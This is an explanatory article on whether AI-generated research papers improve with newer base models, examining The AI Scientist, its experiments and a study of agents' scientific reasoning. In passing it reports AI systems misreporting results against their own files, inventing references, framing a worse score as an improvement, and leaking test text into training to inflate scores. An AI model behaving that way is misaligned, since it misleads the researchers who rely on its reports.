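# Does AI-generated research get better with each generation of AI models?

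## How AI systems produce research papers and how their quality is measured

An automated research system is software that carries a scientific project from the first idea to a finished paper. It is built around a base model, a general-purpose AI model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that handles the reasoning, programming and writing. Attempts to automate discovery date back at least to the 1970s, when DENDRAL inferred chemical structures and the Automated Mathematician looked for mathematical results. Each of those programs handled one narrow task, and large language models later made it possible to combine research tasks in one system. Machine learning was a natural field to try this in because its experiments are programs and need no laboratory.

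The AI Scientist is the best-known attempt to automate research. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described the first version, which produced papers for less than $15 each, in *The AI Scientist*. In March 2026, *Nature* published a fuller account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026). This paper also makes the claim now in dispute, that papers score higher when the base model is more recent and should therefore keep improving.

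### The AI Scientist, step by step

The system starts by building an archive of ideas. A user chooses a subfield, and the base model proposes research directions one at a time, with access to its earlier proposals. Each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The model then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, for up to ten rounds and discards the idea if it finds published work that overlaps too much. Its prompt includes the instruction to be "a harsh critic for novelty", but the model still makes the decision itself.

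In the 2024 version, experiments start from a template, which is working code written by people that trains a small, familiar model. One template trains a miniature language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and edits the template through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. If a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and has up to four more attempts to fix the code. The system takes notes after each run and uses them to guide the next experiment. It then fills in a blank conference paper section by section and searches the literature again for works to cite.

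In the last step, the team's Automated Reviewer, an AI model, scores the manuscript by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five separate reviews, and then a further call to the model does the job of the area chair, who settles disagreements between reviewers at a conference. In the 2024 design, the scores could be added to the archive, which the base model read before proposing its next idea.

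"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" is representative of the output. The base model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, proposed splitting a diffusion model (a program that turns random noise into realistic data) into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail. The code ran, and the error fell by 12.8% on one dataset. On another it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics processors, because the system had no information about which ones it was using. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* article, compared the work to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it succeeds.

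Templates were a serious constraint because a person had to write one for each topic. The template-free version writes its own starting code and replaces the fixed list of experiments with a tree search, in which the system tries many versions of an experiment and extends the most promising. Each node in the tree holds a script and its results, plots and error messages. A node counts as buggy if the script crashes or if a model that can read images detects problems in the plots. In each round, the system picks several nodes to extend in parallel. It sometimes picks a buggy node to repair, and otherwise picks one with promising results and training behaviour.

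The search has four stages. The first is a preliminary investigation, which ends once a basic prototype works. The second adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets. The third runs the main experiments, which test the hypothesis. The fourth runs ablations, which alter or remove one component at a time to find out which ones matter. The last two stages each continue until the computing budget runs out. Between stages, a model selects the best node, and the next stage starts from it. A complete paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours to produce.

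This version produced the system's most famous result. With the organisers' consent, the team sent three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Human reviewers gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Nobody had edited the text, but people had been highly selective. Yamada and colleagues report that the successful paper came from one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts at that idea and one of 24 write-ups. The pipeline would have produced the same paper without this selection, but it would have been mixed in with the others.

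### Base model and scaffold

The scaffold is everything described so far except the base model, including the prompts, the search tools, the order of the stages and the rule for picking nodes. Orchestration is the part of the scaffold that divides work among several agents, checks it and chooses what to pursue. Developers can change the base model and the scaffold independently, and either change can have a large effect on results.

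On *CORE-Bench Hard*, a Princeton University leaderboard, AI systems must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. Scores depend on both the model and the scaffold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47% and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 62%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in the same scaffold, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand. The leaderboard's page for that model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists only 42% in a scaffold named CORE-Agent and 33% in a more general one. The choice of scaffold therefore made a bigger difference than a model generation did, although these are single runs on a task that involves no new research.

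Developers tend to upgrade models and scaffolds together, which complicates any comparison over time. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents Sakana AI's third scaffold. The first ran experiments one after another, the second searched a tree of experiments, and the third runs several coding agents in parallel and checks their work against written criteria. If a paper from 2026 is better than one from 2024, the cause may be the newer model, the newer scaffold, or the larger amount of test-time compute (computing spent while the system works on the task).

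### Four yardsticks

The easiest way to measure a paper's quality is to have a reviewer score the manuscript. The reviewer may be a person, the Automated Reviewer, or the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), a separate AI system calibrated to ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. Whether or not the AI reviewers are accurate, a reviewer who reads only the manuscript will miss whatever it leaves out. Three human reviewers had recommended accepting the workshop paper, but when Yamada and colleagues examined its code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. A neural network can do well on such a test by remembering answers, so the paper's results were less reliable than they looked.

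Checking a paper against its artifacts (the code, logs and result files behind it) can catch misreported results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 papers and then compared the papers with the files. The reported results failed to match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 77% of those by Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But a paper can report its results accurately and still not be worth reading. Codex had the lowest mismatch rate, yet many of its papers were pilot studies too small to establish much. The human inspectors deliberately did not assess novelty, because it is more a matter of opinion than whether a number matches the results file.

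A different approach is to ignore the paper and measure whether the method works. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, turned 1,000 published papers into tasks of this kind. AI agents first rebuild the human authors' method and rerun its experiments, often at a smaller scale. Another AI system then tries to beat it on the same measurements, under rules that prevent it from winning simply by using a larger model or more data. Part of the test stays hidden, to catch solutions that merely fit the visible part. The result is a Frontier-Normalized Improvement, or FNI:

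FNI = 100 × Σ wᶜ δᶜ / (σᶜ b)

The sum runs over the task's metrics, such as accuracy or loss. For each metric *c*, δᶜ is the gain over the human method, wᶜ is the metric's weight, and σᶜ is the spread of results among a fixed group of leading AI systems. Dividing by the spread makes different metrics comparable. The constant *b* scales the score so that the group's average distance from the human method, above or below, is 100. A score of zero means a tie with the human method, and a positive score means an improvement.

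This measure has the great advantage that good prose cannot raise the score, but it applies only to research with a numerical result to improve. Scientist World's selection process removed papers that mainly offered theory, a dataset, a benchmark or a single finding, and favoured those that were cheap to run. The AI system is also given the question, although finding a good question is a large part of research. And a gain may come from routine methods. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents beat the best published result on all 20 of their scientific benchmarks, almost entirely through known engineering tricks.

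Manuscript review scores are moderately correlated with measured gains. Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects on five tasks and ranked them within each task, once by review score and once by final performance. The correlation was 0.44, so one ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other, and choosing the best-reviewed papers would often miss the best methods. On one task, designing a learned optimiser, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

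The strictest test of quality is whether anyone can verify a result, regardless of whether a person or an AI produced it. A program such as Lean can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. In cryptography, a researcher can run an attack and see whether it recovers the secret key. Neither test depends on a reviewer's taste or on trust in the AI system's logs. A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people must still judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant and whether anybody needed it. Some attacks would take too long to run in full, so how much computation they would need remains open to argument. Most research, including most machine learning research, doesn't produce results that can be checked in either of these ways.

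### What "better" could mean

If a developer releases a successor to its base model and a researcher runs it in the same scaffold with the same computing budget, the research could improve in several ways. The average paper might be better, or the best papers might be. Fewer projects might fail because of crashes, invented numbers or unfinished papers. Or the system might make more important discoveries.

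These can come apart, as an early test by The AI Scientist's makers illustrates. They ran the template-based version on the topic of diffusion models with several base models in turn, and each base model built up a list of 51 ideas, starting from one or two simple examples. Yamada and colleagues report an average review score of 2.97 out of 10 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 2.81 for GPT-4o, which is hardly a difference. The best paper scored 4 with Sonnet and 3 with GPT-4o. Yet Sonnet completed 37 papers and GPT-4o only 16, largely because GPT-4o struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language of the field. A paper that never compiles gets no score, so the averages concealed the biggest difference between the two models. (They are rivals and not successive generations, but the same thing could happen with a model and its successor.)

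An improvement in the best paper is of little use unless someone can pick that paper out from the rest. Importance is even harder to measure because it depends on what other researchers later do with a result. None of the figures above bears on importance.

The question is therefore whether a newer base model, with the same scaffold and budget, raises the average, raises the best result, reduces failures or leads to more important discoveries, and how each is measured. The trend in the *Nature* article covers only the average manuscript score. Expert opinion on recent systems is mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked for six days from the starting points of two human projects. Experts rejected both of its papers. The survey also describes ScientistTwo, a system whose papers human reviewers rated on a par with accepted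 conference papers.

There are four competing explanations of what determines the quality of AI-generated research. Sakana AI credits the base model, and predicted in its 2024 announcement of The AI Scientist that the system's flaws would shrink, "likely dramatically", as models improved. Others think the limit is scientific reasoning, because a system can run experiments competently and still fail to revise its conclusions when the results contradict them. Lange and colleagues emphasise search and orchestration, and argue that reliable research depends on how a scaffold coordinates its agents as well as on the model inside it. A fourth group emphasises research judgement, the ability to tell which ideas are new, important and likely to work, because a system that can carry out almost any idea still has to choose one worth pursuing.

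## The view that better models bring better papers

The simplest of the four explanations is that the quality of AI-generated research depends mainly on the base model. Cong Lu, Chris Lu, Robert Lange, Yutaro Yamada, Jeff Clune, David Ha and others who built The AI Scientist have held this view since releasing its first version. In Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), they described the system's performance as "directly tied" to that of its underlying language models, and expected it to keep improving if those models did.

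There is good reason to expect better models to bring better papers, because The AI Scientist calls on a base model at almost every step, and a mistake at any step can spoil the paper. If five steps have to go right and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, all five will go right in 33% of attempts. If a newer model gets each step right 90% of the time, the figure rises to 59%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a modest improvement in the model could greatly improve the papers without any change to the scaffold.

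Until 2026 this was mostly an expectation. The *Nature* article supplied measurements.

### The release-date experiment

The team ran The AI Scientist with eleven base models from three developers, and the Automated Reviewer scored the resulting papers. The dates below come from the models' version names.

| Developer | Base models, oldest first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4 (June 2023); GPT-4o (May 2024); o1 (December 2024); o3 (April 2025) |
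| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024); Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024); Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro; Gemini 2.0 Flash; Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) |

In the template-free version of the system, each model wrote two papers on each of three ideas, according to Yamada and colleagues' supplement. In the template-based version, it wrote one paper on each of three ideas. Each point on the team's graph is the average score of those six or three papers. The template-free runs were allowed 16 or 20 nodes in each of the first two stages of the tree search and 16 in each of the last two, with at most an hour per experiment. They used the image collections Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, and CelebA, which shows celebrities' faces. Researchers often use both to test whether an image classifier relies on misleading cues such as the background.

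Scores rose with the models' release dates. The team reports a P value below 0.00001, so a correlation at least this strong would appear less than once in 100,000 tries if date and score were unrelated. Papers from the most recent models came close, on average, to the borderline for a machine-learning workshop. The team places that borderline at about 4 on the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 10, which is a "borderline reject" at the main conference, although no exact conversion exists. The trend therefore runs from very poor papers to papers that a workshop might accept. It doesn't establish whether scores would rise as readily in the higher range, where main-conference papers lie.

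This is better evidence than a comparison of whole systems from different years, because all eleven models worked inside The AI Scientist and faced the same reviewer. Much of what usually changes between systems therefore stayed the same.

It is less clear how much of the work the eleven models did. The template-free version normally divides its work among several models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o inspects the plots and chooses which experiments to extend, and a reasoning model such as o1 writes the manuscript. Yamada and colleagues introduce the comparison when describing code generation, where Claude Sonnet 4 is the default and the graph shows the results of other choices. Elsewhere they call the model under test the system's "core model". They don't specify whether it also took over proposing ideas, choosing experiments or writing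 the manuscript.

The template-free runs probably compared the models' coding ability. Better coding could easily lead to better papers. If half of a model's scripts crash, half of its 16 nodes in the main stage go to failures, while a more reliable model can use nearly all of them for experiments. But this comparison would not test whether newer models have better ideas, and it might understate the benefit of a new generation. If o3 supplied the ideas in every run, GPT-3.5 Turbo was using ideas from a model about two years newer, and a system built entirely on GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have done worse.

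In the template-based version, one base model performs most of the tasks, so the points from that version may reflect a more complete change of model. The supplement doesn't list which of the eleven models were used in each version. If the newer models were used more often in the template-free version, part of the rise came from the scaffold.

The trend across release dates mixes better training with more compute per answer. The models o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and so use more compute per call than GPT-4 did. The team's settings also allowed Claude Sonnet 4 to write up to 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) per reply, compared with 8,192 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. This doesn't matter for predicting whether next year's system will write better papers, but it does for judging whether a new generation does better with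 the same compute.

Release date is also a poor predictor of paper quality outside the leading developers. In the diffusion-model test, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 1.3 out of 10 and GPT-4o averaged 2.81, although Meta released Llama 3.1 about two months after GPT-4o came out. DeepSeek Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 2.61. The release-date experiment included no Llama or DeepSeek models, so its trend describes how paper quality changed as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google improved their models. Release date is only a proxy for that improvement.

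### More computing for the same model

In another experiment, the team kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the base model for writing code and varied the size of the search. They tested budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, splitting each equally between the main experiments in the third stage and the ablations in the fourth.

The team simulated each budget by cutting off the saved results of the third stage at an earlier point, rather than running a new search. For a budget of 4 nodes, for example, the system picked the better of the first two nodes of the third stage and ran two ablation nodes from there. For a budget of 16, it chose among the first eight nodes and ran eight ablation nodes. At every budget, it wrote two papers for each of three ideas. The Automated Reviewer scored each paper five times, so every point on the graph is an average of 30 scores.

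Scores rose with the budget, and Yamada and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. Reusing the saved search was sensible because a lucky early experiment then helps every budget, but reuse also gives the larger budgets a built-in advantage. The first two nodes are among the first eight, so the best of the eight should be at least as good as the best of the two, provided the model choosing between them is consistent. The informative finding is that this advantage carried through to the finished manuscripts.

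The builders of The AI Scientist see this as a second route to better papers, because cheaper computing would make deeper searches affordable even if base models stopped improving. But the experiment covers only three doublings, and its node counts leave out the first two stages, which every paper needed. Total computing per paper therefore rose less than eightfold. It is also unknown whether a 64-node search would have improved the papers further.

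### How many independent results are there?

The thirty scores for each point come from only three ideas. If an idea is weak, both papers about it are likely to be weak, and all ten reviews of those papers will tend to have low scores. The tenth review therefore adds much less information than a review of a paper on a new idea would.

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for this. If there are *n* scores in total, *m* scores for each idea, and a correlation of ρ between scores that share an idea, the scores carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

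n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is 30 and *m* is 10. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, so that half of the variation in scores comes from differences between ideas. Then n_eff is 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), which means the 30 scores give about as much information as 5.5 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. At 0.2, the scores would be equivalent to about eleven independent ones, and at 0.8, to fewer than four. Fixing the problem requires more ideas, because more reviews of papers on the same three would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million such reviews would be equivalent to no more than six independent scores.

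The error bars in the compute experiment show the standard error across all 30 scores, as if they were independent. If individual scores typically vary by one point, that calculation gives a standard error of 0.18. With an effective sample size of 5.5, it would be 0.43, so the bars should be more than twice as wide.

However, this correction is too harsh for a comparison between budgets. The same three ideas appear at every budget, so an idea that is good in general raises all four points by a similar amount. The comparison then depends on how much a deeper search improves each idea, and there are three examples of that. It would be fairly encouraging if all three ideas gained, but the average could look the same if one gained a great deal and the other two did not change.

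The release-date experiment has a similar weakness, which affects how much weight its P value deserves. A P value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no relationship, and it depends on both how closely the points follow a line and how many independent results there are. If the team treated the eleven model averages as its data, a P value of 0.00001 would require a correlation of about 0.95, which is close to a straight line. If it treated 66 papers (six for each model) as independent, a correlation of 0.51 would be enough. If it treated 330 review scores (five for each paper) as independent, the correlation would only need to be 0.24, which on a graph looks like a cloud with a slight tilt.

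Yamada and colleagues report the P value without saying which of these units they used. The upward trend is still easy to believe, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was far worse at programming than o3. Its steepness is much less certain, especially among the most recent models, which matter most for a forecast.

### The workshop trial

Both experiments relied on an AI reviewer, which the team had found to agree with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. In the ICLR 2025 trial, human reviewers judged papers that the team submitted to a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers about the failures and limits of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

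The one paper that reached the threshold for acceptance had an average score of 6.33, in the top 45% of submissions. It reported that its proposed method for helping neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways had not worked. A negative result suited this workshop well and might have been harder to get accepted elsewhere.

People had selected heavily for all three submissions. At each step in the table, they picked one candidate from the number shown.

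| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise and calibration | 25 (the same pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |

The team first looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that the system had a realistic chance of carrying out, then discarded attempts in which the code failed or didn't test the hypothesis. Finally, the team checked the manuscripts for missing citations, broken figures and excess length. For the pest-detection paper, people also found the dataset and rewrote the prompt to steer the system towards practical subjects such as agriculture and public health.

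The trial therefore measures the best the system could do with an expert choosing, whereas the release-date graph shows averages. The trial also tested only one configuration of the system, so it provides no evidence about whether papers improve from one generation of models to the next.

The trial can help interpret the scores. With its usual conference instructions, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team adapted the instructions to a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is a good sign, though picking one of the three papers at random would have given the same result one time in three.

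Outside researchers were less impressed by the acceptance itself. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, remarked that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. Her point is supported by the odds, since three submissions with a 70% chance each would bring 2.1 acceptances on average, and at least one 97% of the time. But they would also bring one or none about a fifth of the time, so three papers are too few to tell whether the system's chosen papers were worse than typical submissions.

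The acceptance was also provisional. Sakana AI acknowledged in 2025 that the organisers had skipped the final stage of review, when they could in theory have rejected the paper, because they knew the team would withdraw it. The organisers later told the team that they would very probably have accepted it. The team itself judged that one of the three papers was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year. Clune told Scientific American that the system's papers were "okay but not great".

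### From the trend to a forecast

Clune and his colleagues argue that the trend matters more than the quality of those papers, and they are frank about how much needs to improve. The system often proposes nearly the same idea in different runs. It struggles to compare methods fairly, for example with the same number of parameters or the same running time. In some language-modelling experiments it gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict, which produced impressive but meaningless scores. It sometimes misjudges which of two numbers is larger, and it invents references.

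Yamada and colleagues regard many of these failures as "symptomatic of the limitations of current-generation models". They expect many of them to disappear, because models are improving quickly and better models have so far produced better papers. They cite the growing length of tasks AI can complete, and predict that problems with implementation, debugging and consistency will probably be solved soon. They also note that machine learning methods that barely worked at first have often become very good within a few years, thanks to more computing power, more data and better techniques.

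When *Nature* published the article, Sakana AI put the argument more strongly, announcing "a clear scaling law" and concluding that future versions of The AI Scientist would be "substantially more capable". Clune expects a flood of poor papers in the short term, followed by AI systems that are far better at science than people.

The argument is most convincing for mistakes that have a definite correction, such as a script that crashes, a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, or a claim that 0.090 is larger than 0.093. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make general-purpose models better at avoiding these mistakes, and a research system benefits without extra work. An unfair comparison is harder to eliminate because the code can run perfectly and the numbers can be accurate, so the system has to notice that something is wrong with the design.

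The team itself does not expect larger models to solve everything. The *Nature* article leaves open how far AI systems can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps of science. In their supplement, Yamada and colleagues go further and say that scaling current methods alone cannot solve the most significant limitations, such as those in forming hypotheses that change how researchers in a field think and in judging whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They believe The AI Scientist lacks that judgement. They also warn that some weaknesses of AI, such as stating falsehoods with confidence, have proved surprisingly persistent.

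They offer one anecdote as a counterexample. The AI Scientist proposed an idea that a human team later pursued independently, carried out better, and published in the journal *Physica D* to some acclaim. The case suggests that the system can propose worthwhile ideas, but it is a single success from a very large number of proposals, and nobody recognised the idea's value until people had done the work. The view they defend is therefore narrower than the headline. They are confident that better models will bring more competent papers, but unsure whether better models will bring great ones.

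The term "scaling law" is also too strong for what the experiment found. In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates performance to a measured input. A simple version is *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is a model's error, *C* is the computing used to train it, and *a* and *b* are constants. Researchers can estimate the constants from experiments on small models, predict the error of a much larger model, and then train that model to check the prediction.

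The horizontal axis of the *Nature* graph shows dates, so a line through the points can predict future results only if developers keep improving their models at the same pace and in the same ways. A real law would need a measure of each model's capability that is independent of the papers, such as its results on programming and reasoning tests. Researchers could then fit a curve to the older models and predict a new model's review scores before it had written any papers. The team did not report such a test.

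Review scores stop at 10, so a straight-line trend cannot continue indefinitely. There is also no reason to think that each point is equally hard to gain. A paper can move from 2 to 4 largely by removing obvious errors, but to move from 6 to 8 it needs a contribution that other researchers value, and the team itself has doubts about that step.

### A comparison with 2026 models

The newest model in the *Nature* experiment was nine months old when the article appeared. In October 2026, some of the same researchers made a similar comparison with more recent models as part of the work on their third scaffold. Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects using 14 combinations of a base model and a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. Each combination wrote one paper per task. The Automated Reviewer scored the papers using the same version of o4-mini, from April 2025.

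Newer models again tended to score higher. Scores changed relatively little when Lange and colleagues ran the same model in different coding tools, and the choice of model mattered more. On CORE-Bench Hard, by contrast, the scaffold mattered more than the model. One reason may be that the coding tool was only the inner part of the scaffold here, and the layer that coordinated the research was the same for every combination.

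The new comparison improves on the old one because its result depends less on whether three particular ideas happened to be good. Its five tasks range from predicting the frames of a video game to tuning the settings of other programs. But people prepared the tasks and decided how to measure success, so the models did not have to find a research question. The 14 combinations also contain fewer than 14 models, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each appear in three different tools. Because the scaffold and the tasks were new, the scores can't be added to the earlier graph to find out whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

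The upward trend was clearer for Claude models than for GPT models when each family worked in its developer's own tool. If every new generation reliably brought better papers, the trend should appear in both families. The difference could easily be noise, because the comparison included only four models per family and five papers per model. The *Nature* experiment has the same limitation, with three to five models from each developer. Most of the evidence for the trend comes from pooling developers across several years. The evidence is considerably weaker for a research group deciding whether to switch to the successor of the model it already uses.

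## The view that scientific reasoning sets the limit

An AI system can run an experiment competently and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Scientists are supposed to test their hypotheses, look for evidence against them and change their minds when they find it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI agents seldom do this, even when they reach the right answer. The team, based mainly in Jena and Delhi, works on AI for chemistry and materials science.

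If they are right, scores could rise with each model generation while the reasoning stays as poor as before, because marking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful deduction. They also believe that better scaffolds cannot fix the problem and that developers will have to train models to reason scientifically.

### Eight kinds of laboratory work

The team built test laboratories in eight domains. In four, the agent has to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, modelling a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict the properties of materials, or operating a real atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to work out a hidden answer: the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra, the metal ions dissolved in a sample, or the layout of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from chemicals on sale, falls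 between these two kinds.

In the ion puzzle, the agent mixes solutions, performs flame tests and watches for coloured solids, while a simulator computes what the agent would see. The sample is small, so wasted tests use up material the agent may need later. The easiest version has three to five common ions to choose from, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react in similar ways.

Three base models attempted the tasks: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each worked in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and commands in a single stream of text, while in structured tool calling it issues commands in a fixed format that software can read directly. The team collected more than 25,000 runs in total.

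The agents were much better at following procedures than at solving puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the catalyst surface correctly every time in both scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, it scored 60% on the easiest version of the ion puzzle and 28% on the hardest, while GPT-4o scored 6% and 0%.

The team also stresses how unreliable the agents were. On the ion and spectroscopy puzzles, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. This result is less damning than it sounds, because an agent that was right 60% of the time would also have less than a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

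### Separating the model from the scaffold

To find out why some agents did better, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model written questions about every domain. Some tested knowledge and others tested reasoning. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

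Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The method keeps a model from looking strong merely because its questions were easy.

The team then used these estimates to predict *p*, an agent's chance of success in the laboratory. In outline, the equation was:

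log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + λ*K* + ψ*R* + scaffold + tool instructions + domain and difficulty + task

*K* and *R* are the model's knowledge and reasoning abilities in that domain, and λ and ψ are their weights. A variance decomposition then splits the variation in predicted success among the terms. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. Across eight versions of the equation, the model's share ranged from 31% to 46%, while the scaffold and other minor factors together stayed below 4%.

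This is good news for the builders of The AI Scientist, who also give most of the credit to the base model.

However, the percentages depend heavily on what the team chose to compare. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds were minimal. Three similar models in two very different scaffolds could have produced the opposite result. With only three models, it is also hard to tell whether reasoning ability was the cause, because the model that reasoned best may also have been better at everything else.

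The scaffold also had some large effects that its small figure does not show. GPT-OSS-120B never built the catalyst surface correctly in ReAct, but always did with structured tool calling, and its score on the easiest synthesis problems rose from 5% to 78%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in ReAct on the middle version of the ion puzzle, scoring 46% there and 22% with structured tool calling. The equation uses a single scaffold effect for all three models, so opposite effects partly cancel out.

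Formatting errors are a likely reason for GPT-OSS's trouble. About 41% of its runs contained malformed replies, such as a missing closing tag in ReAct, which the team deliberately did not repair. A scaffold that asked the model to try again might have fixed many of those runs. The 1.5% is therefore specific to the two scaffolds tested and is a poor guide to how much scaffolds in general can achieve.

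### Turning a run into a graph

The team also studied traces, the written records of what agents thought and did, because success rates don't show how an agent reached its answer. They took a sample of ReAct runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each trace into a graph. The nodes are hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer. Arrows show how the nodes are connected, for example that a test produced evidence or a judgment contradicts a hypothesis. When an agent changes its mind, an arrow marked as an update leads from the old hypothesis to the new one.

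In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It simulated the spectrum of one candidate, an isopropyl ester. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester", it wrote. Soon afterwards it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are only approximate.

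This was a bad excuse. A simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the structure of the molecule. In the graph, an arrow from the agent's judgment to its hypothesis marks the contradiction, but no arrow leads to a revised hypothesis.

Agents left evidence unused in 68% of traces, stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53%, and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. They revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%.

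The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that received 20 pieces of evidence per trace and had a 95% chance of using each one would still leave at least one unused in about 64% of its traces. The annotation rules also count every reply from a tool as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been saved. This may be why the rate was highest, at 82%, in the domains with a known procedure, where file handling is routine.

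The 26% is also hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no need to revise it, and some procedural tasks hardly call for a hypothesis at all. A more informative figure would be how often agents revised a hypothesis after encountering evidence against it.

Using an AI annotator may also have made the agents look worse. It was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link can make evidence look ignored. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily have missed a connection between an early result and a late conclusion. Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the annotations, but they were judging whether the existing labels and links were correct, which is not a good way to find missing ones.

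The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. The team writes that a human practitioner would adapt to the demands of each task, but it didn't record chemists solving the same puzzles and turn their notes into graphs. Chemists surely leave some observations unused too. The isopropyl answer is a failure by any standard, but without a human comparison we can't tell whether 68% is a high rate.

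### Do better models reason differently?

The rates are more useful for comparing models, because the same annotator applied the same rules to all three. According to Ríos-García and colleagues, stronger models know more, carry out procedures more accurately and propose more hypotheses, but they connect hypotheses and evidence in much the same way as weaker ones. If they are right, a new generation of models would get more answers right but would not do better science.

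Their own breakdown by model doesn't fit this claim very well:

| Share of traces in which the agent… | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| tested one hypothesis in several ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| stated a hypothesis without testing it | 48% | 44% | 72% |
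| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, revised its position in response to evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o and three times as often as GPT-OSS. It was also the most likely to test a hypothesis in several ways. On these measures, the stronger model does seem to have reasoned more scientifically.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. GPT-OSS solved far fewer puzzles than Claude but left evidence unused in less than half as many traces. This is probably due more to the measure than to the models, since Claude made more tool calls and so had more evidence to leave unused.

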